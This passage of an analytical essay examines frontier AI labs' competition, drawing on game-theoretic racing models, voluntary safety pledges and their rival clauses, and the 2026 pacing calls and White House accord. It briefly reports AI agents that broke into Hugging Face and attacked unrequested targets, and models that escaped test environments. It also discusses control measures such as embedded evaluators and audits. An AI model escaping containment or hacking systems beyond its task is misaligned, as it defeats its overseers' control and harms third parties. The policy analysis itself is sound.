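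This is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' advice about information, because firms that can respond to each other can reward restraint. The assumption that they can respond seems more realistic for companies that release several models a year. But the model includes only two firms, so it can't show how a third would affect the balance between racing and pacing.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

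*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how the number of labs affects the race. It models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of N labs spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses what fraction to spend on capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also has dangerous models in use for longer. In the main scenario, the gain in knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

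A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab is worth B and one of them also wins a prize Π. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. In the main scenario, a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Gan then asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Let V be the amount by which the danger falls when all labs take a month longer, measured as a reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up). A lab that delays alone weighs one benefit against two costs:

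- The danger falls by only V/N, because the lab's own models cause one Nth of it.
- The lab receives its payoff a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r.
- Its chance of winning the prize, which is 1/N when all the labs are level, falls by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Here κ measures how strongly the prize depends on finishing early.

To turn the last item into a share of the lab's value, one multiplies it by Π and divides by what the lab expects to be worth, Π/N + B. The result is κ(N − 1)Π/(N(Π + NB)). The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying both sides by N gives

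V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

The right-hand side is the lab's threshold. A common rule has a much lower threshold because, if all labs slow down together, the danger falls by the full V and no lab's odds change. The only loss is then from discounting, so the condition is V ≥ r.

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at about 7.5% and Π at three times B. The hurdle is then 5.0% a month with two labs (0.5% plus 7.5% × 3/5), 8.3% with three (0.75% plus 7.5% × 2 × 3/6) and 10.6% with four (1% plus 7.5% × 3 × 3/7).

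| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five racing labs | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

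The fifth lab adds no further risk because four labs already put everything except the 5% for safety into research.

These are illustrative calibrations, not forecasts. Most of the figures for three labs are inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that three labs spend half their computing power on research. The model's contribution is the difference between the three-lab row and the others.

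Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, about a third of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. But two labs still finish in less than half the time they would choose together, and their hurdle is 20 times as high. Even a common rule that could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months would bring the chance of catastrophe to 47%, slightly better than having one lab fewer.

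The advantage from finishing early, κ, matters as much as the number of labs. With three labs, the chance of catastrophe is 49% if κ is halved, slightly less than with two labs at the original κ, and 81% if κ is doubled, the same as with four labs. If customers could easily switch to a better model from another company, an early lead would be worth less, which might reduce the danger as much as a merger would.

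### How much of the race is business stealing

Gan can separate the two reasons for racing. If the prize no longer depends on speed but each lab still ignores most of the danger it causes to the others, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If the labs still compete for the prize but count all the danger from their own research, it falls to 33%.

Removing either reason first therefore closes most of the gap between racing and a common rule. The two reasons multiply each other, since a lab that counts only a third of the danger also needs only a third of the reward to justify going faster. Averaged over both orders of removal, business stealing accounts for about 65% of the gap.

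That share depends on how dangerous the technology is. If full speed has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, business stealing accounts for only 44%. The racing labs' hurdle is then 1.7% a month, about seven times that of a common rule instead of 33 times. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to about 4%, which is still a large improvement. (Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings at once.)

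The estimates for two and four labs also depend on the main version's assumption that the total danger at a given pace is the same whether two labs or five are working. This isolates how the number of labs affects incentives, but it leaves out the added risk of something going wrong at each extra lab.

In Gan's alternative, each lab adds a fixed amount of danger at a given pace. The hurdle is about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so the labs race hardest when there are three. Total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculates, from one to five. Interpolating between the published figures gives roughly a 56% chance of catastrophe with two labs and 83% with four. Having two labs instead of three thus helps about as much as before, but mainly because there is one less source of danger, as the remaining two labs slow down much less than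 before.

Two of the model's simplifications probably exaggerate how hard the labs race. The labs earn nothing from customers during takeoff, although computing power moved out of research would bring in revenue. They also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't respond to each other's progress as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. The common rule maximizes the labs' own value and ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody else, so society would probably want to go slower still, though a research share of 0.06% leaves little room for that.

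### When one lab slows down alone

Gan also calculates what happens if one of three labs restrains itself and the other two choose the best response.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of the other two | Chance of catastrophe | If all three had the same limit | Share of the common rule's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
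| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The other labs slow down from their original 50%, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect, but not by much. A lab that practically stops its research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points but is itself worse off, because it finishes years after its rivals and has little chance of winning the prize.

Whether rivals slow down depends on how many labs are racing. Gan finds that if the labs start out equal, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down when Π/B, the ratio of the prize to B, is larger than N(N − 2). This is always true with two labs. With three, the prize must be more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. Below these thresholds, rivals speed up. The main scenario is exactly at the threshold for three labs, so rivals barely react to a small cut but slow down after a large one.

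This gives a pair of labs an advantage that a group of four may lack. If one of two labs slows down a little, the other has a selfish reason to slow down as well, so they might slow down in steps without a formal pact. But they would not reach the coordinated pace this way, because each would still want to go faster than that whatever the other did.

### Would the labs sign?

All four models compare racing with restraint, but none lets developers decide whether to join a pact that others may form without them. No published study appears to have applied the test of internal and external stability to AI developers.

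LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, simulated AI researchers who copy one another's behaviour, and found that cooperation on ethical rules works best in small groups when it requires little sacrifice and the perceived risk of failure is high. Their model has no race or signed agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement would give the first defector the smallest advantage, but it considers only two sides and leaves out outsiders.

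Gan's published figures are detailed enough for a rough version of the missing test. Suppose all the labs adopt the common rule and then one leaves openly. The remaining labs choose the best joint pace for themselves, and the leaver chooses its own. The table compares this case with one in which a lab secretly speeds up while the rest stay at the coordinated pace. It gives each lab's approximate payoff in units of B.

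| Labs | All race | All keep the common rule | One leaves openly: payoff of the leaver | One cheats secretly: payoff of the cheater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

With three labs, none gains by leaving the pact. If one leaves, the other two go back to spending about 3% of their computing power on research, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 6% to about 47%. The leaver's better odds of winning the prize don't make up for the added danger. With four labs, the three that remain stay slow enough that the leaver gains.

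The standard climate model has the same break between three and four, probably by coincidence. The payoffs here are rough, and leaving openly changes a lab's payoff only slightly, so a different value for the prize could easily move the break. A firmer conclusion is that a lab gains little or loses by leaving openly in all three cases, because the others respond. Cheating secretly raises a lab's payoff by about 40% with two labs, 70% with three and nearly 100% with four.

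Having fewer labs thus makes cheating less tempting, but it doesn't remove the need for verification. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about deals between pairs of labs. When there are few labs, each can easily identify possible partners and notice violations, but every deal still takes resources to set up and verify. If each pair needed its own deal, three labs would need three deals and five labs would need ten.

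### What it costs to catch a cheater

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that can agree to pause, pay for monitoring, and then either comply or secretly advance. If either refuses the agreement, both race, so neither can free-ride by staying out, and cheating is the only way to exploit the other.

In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it advances without the other finding out in time. A cheater that gets caught also gets 1.0, because the other country resumes development. If the chance of catching it in time is q, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This is no better than pausing once q reaches about 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they miss it two times out of three. A government that mainly fears a successful breakout might still want a much higher chance of detection.

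The cost of reaching 32% depends on how much time the inspectors have. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up, and an adequate inspection system costs each side less than it gains from the agreement. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up in less and less time. After two years it would need less than six months. In Gan's example, inspections become too expensive after about 19 months, when the time to catch up has fallen below seven months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

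The model is about countries, but it suggests a problem for closely matched companies. If the lagging country has as many chips as the leader but is six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two sides would accept. Similar companies may find it easier to agree on equal terms, but they would have less time to discover that one of them was cheating.

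## Safety pledges from 2023 to 2025 and their escape clauses

The first safety pacts among AI developers did little to catch violations because most assigned no one to check for them. Companies made their promises publicly, usually at a government's request, and outsiders mostly had to trust them. There were four main pacts between 2023 and 2025.

| Pact | Who joined | Who stayed out | Main promise | Penalty for a breach |
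| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, 16 by July 2024 | xAI, Chinese developers | Test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, share information on risks | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | 4 companies, 6 by May 2024 | xAI, Chinese developers | Work together on safety practices | None announced |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, more by February 2025 | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish risk limits, and stop if a model can't stay within them | None |
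| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Most leading Western developers | Meta; xAI signed one chapter of three | Assess and reduce severe risks, document models, respect copyright | Fines under the EU's AI Act |

Getting most of the leading Western developers to sign was clearly the easier part. Broad agreements tend to be shallow, so it matters whether these pledges required anything the companies weren't already going to do.

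### What the White House signatories could show

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the eight commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The White House accord of 2026 is a separate agreement.

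The July terms applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, they let a company just behind the leaders release new models without any obligations. In September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, so the terms also covered companies that never reach the frontier.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies that made the commitments had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a point only if the company itself had published evidence of meeting the item. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%.

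| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with a government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

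Every company told the public what its models can do, which the market rewards anyway, as Wang and colleagues note. Few could show evidence of keeping the commitments that mainly benefit other people, such as giving governments early information. The theory predicts roughly this pattern for a broad pact.

The scores measure disclosure, however, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Some may have good security and prefer not to describe it. The average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, since a reward works only if people know about it. The scores also can't show whether signing the pact changed what any company did.

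Early signatories scored better, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum separates high from low scores even more clearly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The Forum doesn't limit what its members may build, so they have few rules to break. But it publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies keep their voluntary commitments, and these may have helped.

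All six Forum members had signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the September average. Inflection is only one company, and an unusual case because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024, but its score gives some reason to doubt that signing early matters in itself. The high scorers may have done well because they are large frontier developers with enough staff to write safety reports.

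### Sixteen signatures and ten frameworks

The Seoul commitments were broader and, on paper, much more demanding. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among the signatories. Each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

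Companies from several continents signed a promise to stop, but each sets its own thresholds for stopping, so the promise is not the clear counterexample to the paradox that it appears to be. In the standard model, this would be like a treaty in which each country promises to make whatever effort it chooses. A country can keep such a promise by doing exactly what it would have done alone. The commitments did require the companies to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, so that others could at least compare them.

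METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies, in a version from after May 2025. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen signatories. That leaves ten of sixteen that had kept the one promise anybody could check with a web search:

- Published: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI
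- Not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu

Signatories near the frontier were more likely to have published a framework. Of the five that scored above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2026, only Z.ai had not. A company like Samsung may have decided that none of its models was dangerous enough to need one. But it had promised to publish one, and the pact has no penalty for breaking that promise.

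The Seoul commitments gathered more signatures than the White House commitments had at first, but many of the additional signatories contributed little. This did no obvious harm to the companies that kept their word. The greater risk is that a list of sixteen names gives the impression that sixteen companies are exercising restraint.

### A code with a law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI rests on legal obligations, so it is not a self-enforcing agreement. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks from their most capable models, and signing the code is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the act, which provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

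This changes what a company gains by staying out. Meta's refusal would have been ordinary free-riding under the Seoul commitments, but here it mostly means that Meta must prove its compliance another way. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. The safety obligations apparently did not deter xAI, either because it accepted them or because the law would have imposed something similar anyway.

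Voluntary pledges can also later become law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices match the EU code and California's law. The treaty models leave out this benefit. A pledge too weak to restrain anyone can still give legislators a text to start from, and the companies that signed it will find it harder to call that text unreasonable.

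California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they write the framework themselves and can rewrite it. The wording of the companies' own policies therefore matters, and the three best-known policies all contain passages about what happens if a rival is less careful.

### The clauses about rivals

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April 2025. It covers the possibility that another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only on three conditions:

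- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this passage as soon as it appeared. The conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Its internal safety group advises on such decisions but can't block them, although the board can reverse them.

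Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (latest version 3.1, April 2026) describes the safety of frontier models as a global public good. The company writes that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It therefore considers what other models are available when deciding whether a model that criminals could misuse is safe enough to release. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise in that passage to announce when it relies on this argument or to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the less careful rival.

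Whether a rival's carelessness justifies weaker safeguards depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model that refuses least, so a single unguarded model makes the safeguards on equally capable models much less useful. This is close to the weakest-link case. But if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, a rival's carelessness is no excuse, because the two developers' risks add up.

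Google DeepMind roughly follows this distinction. It lists rivals' models as a consideration when deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, but not when deciding whether to deploy one that could automate AI research. It does compare its security with that of others in both cases. OpenAI's clause covers all the dangers that its framework tracks, including self-improving AI, although the condition about overall risk should rule out most uses of the clause in that case.

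Anthropic rewrote its whole policy to address this problem. According to GovAI, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to these recommendations. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

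An appendix then lists what Anthropic does promise, depending on its competitors:

- If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their level of safety, and delay until it can.
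- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay.

The list doesn't cover the case where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to. OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's on Epoch's index in November 2026, so Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead. Its promise to delay would then apply only if every close competitor was demonstrably careful.

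These promises may apply soon. Anthropic defines a highly capable model mainly by whether AI can replace its research staff or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic also revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits that it has proven difficult to pin down, which may make it harder for rivals to tell when the promises apply and to rely on them.

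People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, argues in effect that the policy always had an escape clause. Earlier versions said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, although the post concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. Both views can be right, because the policy did include the clause but earned much of its credit from people who didn't expect Anthropic to use it.

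### Deterrent or way out

A promise that depends on rivals isn't necessarily weaker than an unconditional one. In the restrain-or-not game with five players, a member gained by leaving the full pact because the other four kept restraining. If each player promises to restrain only while all the others do, quitting cuts a player's payoff from 5 to 0, and the pact of five holds, much as it would under a believable threat in a repeated game.

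The same condition lets one company undo the whole pact. If one of the five will never restrain, the other four withdraw and get nothing, although they could have had 3 each by restraining without it. A looser promise, to restrain as long as at least four companies do, avoids this. But then one company can safely free-ride, so only four will restrain, and the average payoff is 4 instead of 5.

The strict promise has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that some player can't be persuaded is below 1/N, where N is the number of players (provided that a pact of all but one is still worthwhile). That limit is 25% with four players, 20% with five and 0.5% with two hundred. A handful of companies can therefore reasonably set stricter conditions than a climate treaty could, unless they are fairly sure that one of them will refuse.

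The actual clauses differ greatly from these simple threats. OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves to do less on safety, which deters a rival only if the rival would lose something when they do. A rival is unlikely to lose anything under OpenAI's conditions, because OpenAI's weaker safeguards would still have to be stricter than the rival's. The conditions do limit the damage that one outsider can do, but if every other developer adopted the same clause, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful company.

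Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards has the opposite effect. A competitor considering an expensive safety measure may worry about losing ground to Anthropic, but less so if Anthropic will adopt the measure too. This works only if the competitor believes the promise and can show Anthropic what it has done, which again requires some way for the companies to see inside each other.

The best evidence that such conditions serve as a way out is that Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because it expected a careless rival, before anyone had defected. Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

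In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI restricted its own training. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking ability. It paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing power. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became that dangerous, but it announced a rewrite only afterwards, in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applied the old version and set out stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

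So a leading developer can slow down because of its own rules, rather than citing a less careful rival as a reason not to. But a pause of a few weeks barely weakens its position. Leads at the frontier are short, so a company that needed a year to make a model safe would probably lose its lead, and would have much more reason to look for a way to use its escape clause.

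## The 2026 calls to slow down and the White House accord

In September 2026, the heads of most leading Western developers said publicly that the industry should slow down, but the accord their companies had signed by the end of the month doesn't slow it down. This is probably the best test so far of the small-coalition paradox among AI developers, because nearly every leading company in the West took part.

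### The July statement

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research that improves AI. The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They wanted this option because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

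The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described the free-rider problem almost exactly, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

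In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms both prefer pacing and race only because each expects the other to race. A public statement signed by senior people at several rivals could change those expectations by creating common knowledge. But if a firm does better by racing even when its rival holds back, a statement changes nothing, and an employee who signs one gives up very little.

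### Amodei's three steps

By September, OpenAI was also considering a slowdown. Sam Altman told employees that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, so a pause in training might also have freed chips for paying customers.

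On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it had begun to help build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

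The essay also answers an obvious question, which is what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The plan for getting that time has three steps:

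1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
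3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, inspection, immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require it of the others. Putting inspection before any limit on speed is sensible because secret cheating is the main threat to a pact among a few closely matched companies.

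*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all agreed with the essay within hours. The leaders of four of the five largest Western developers, all but Meta's, had now backed pacing. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that Altman expected the shift towards safety to have downsides but thought it worthwhile.

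Agreeing with an essay is easy, and none of the endorsements settled who would slow down or by how much. Altman's promise on evaluators was more substantial. One company took a step, and its closest rival promised the same step on the same day. In a group of two hundred, nobody would notice one member's move that quickly, let alone respond to it.

### What the White House accord requires

Less than three weeks later, on 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" on the same day.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The accord takes up a single page, not counting the signatures, and asks each company to set up four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President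 Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes at length:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
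- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them either way, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

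Recent failures explain some of the accord's content. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the passage about hacking to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models escaped their test environments. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. With the fourth layer's board committee, such warnings should reach directors as well as executives.

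The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, contains no penalties, and sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

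### Promises, offers and requests

The statements made between July and November include unilateral promises, conditional offers and requests to a government. A company can keep a unilateral promise whatever its rivals do, but a conditional offer takes effect only if others take part, and a request to a government commits nobody until the government acts.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
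| July | 1,171 employees | Tools for pacing the frontier | Request to government |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Unilateral promise |
| 12 September | OpenAI | The same kind of access for evaluators | Promise that matches a rival's |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Common limits for developers in democracies | Request to government and rivals |
| 29 September | Six companies | Four layers of controls | Unilateral promises, made together |
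| 22 November | OpenAI | Common caps on capability | Conditional offer |
| 30 November | Anthropic | A 14-day wait and a training delay of at least six weeks | Unilateral promise |
| 30 November | Anthropic | A law with five elements, including speed limits | Request to government |

The unilateral promises are the least burdensome items in the table. Every measure that would slow the whole industry is either a request or an offer that depends on other companies taking part. A free-rider problem would produce this pattern even if everyone were sincere, because a company that wants the industry to slow down is still worse off if it slows down first.

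The three proposals from November go further than the accord. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers promise not to exceed common caps until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached specific milestones. The caps would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to 凤凰网's *监管风暴前夜，OpenAI首席科学家抛出重磅提议* (2026), a Chinese account based on Bloomberg's reporting, Pachocki didn't propose a level or start date for the first cap. Altman called Pachocki's article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

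A common cap suits a small group of unequal companies because the company in front reaches it first and has to wait, while the others continue until they reach it too. The leader therefore gives up the most, which normally makes it reluctant to agree. In November, though, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level on Epoch's index, so neither could expect to wait long for the other. Companies would find it easier to agree on a cap then than when one of them is six months ahead.

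Perplexity may be a reasonable choice because an evaluator with access to a model can measure it the same way at every company, as long as the evaluator uses the same text for each model and keeps that text secret. But perplexity mostly reflects the first stage of training. A developer could stay under the cap and still make its model much more capable through later training, or by letting it work longer on each problem. This may be why Pachocki also wants to use other measures.

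Choosing the level looks harder than choosing the measure. Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult pacing is, even before it tried to get every other developer to agree on a method.

### Anthropic's wait and delay

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements:

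- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. As a first step towards following these principles voluntarily, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that it also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

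The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would keep each model from improving its successors until the next one was ready, while a 14-day wait would leave 76 of the 90 days for that work. The theory would predict roughly this behavior, with a company accepting a much shorter wait alone than it wants for everyone.

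The training delay sets Anthropic back more. Six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points on Epoch's index at the long-run rate of 14 points a year, or about 3.6 at the faster pace between June and November. Since leads at the frontier have rarely lasted much longer than three months, Anthropic could well lose first place for a while. But the delay is only 6% to 12% of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

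Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't regard six weeks as a serious loss. They may have thought it would improve the company's reputation or make little difference.

Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which a company might go first without losing by it. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. In the restrain-or-not game with b at 2 and c at 5, this adds a private reward for restraint. If the reward is worth more than 3, every player restrains without a pact.

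This could explain why safety reports and outside evaluators have spread from company to company. It seems less likely to get companies to slow down, because an ambitious researcher may prefer the company with the most capable model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads others to race too. He considers the safety standard at the "top" woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the bargain is good.

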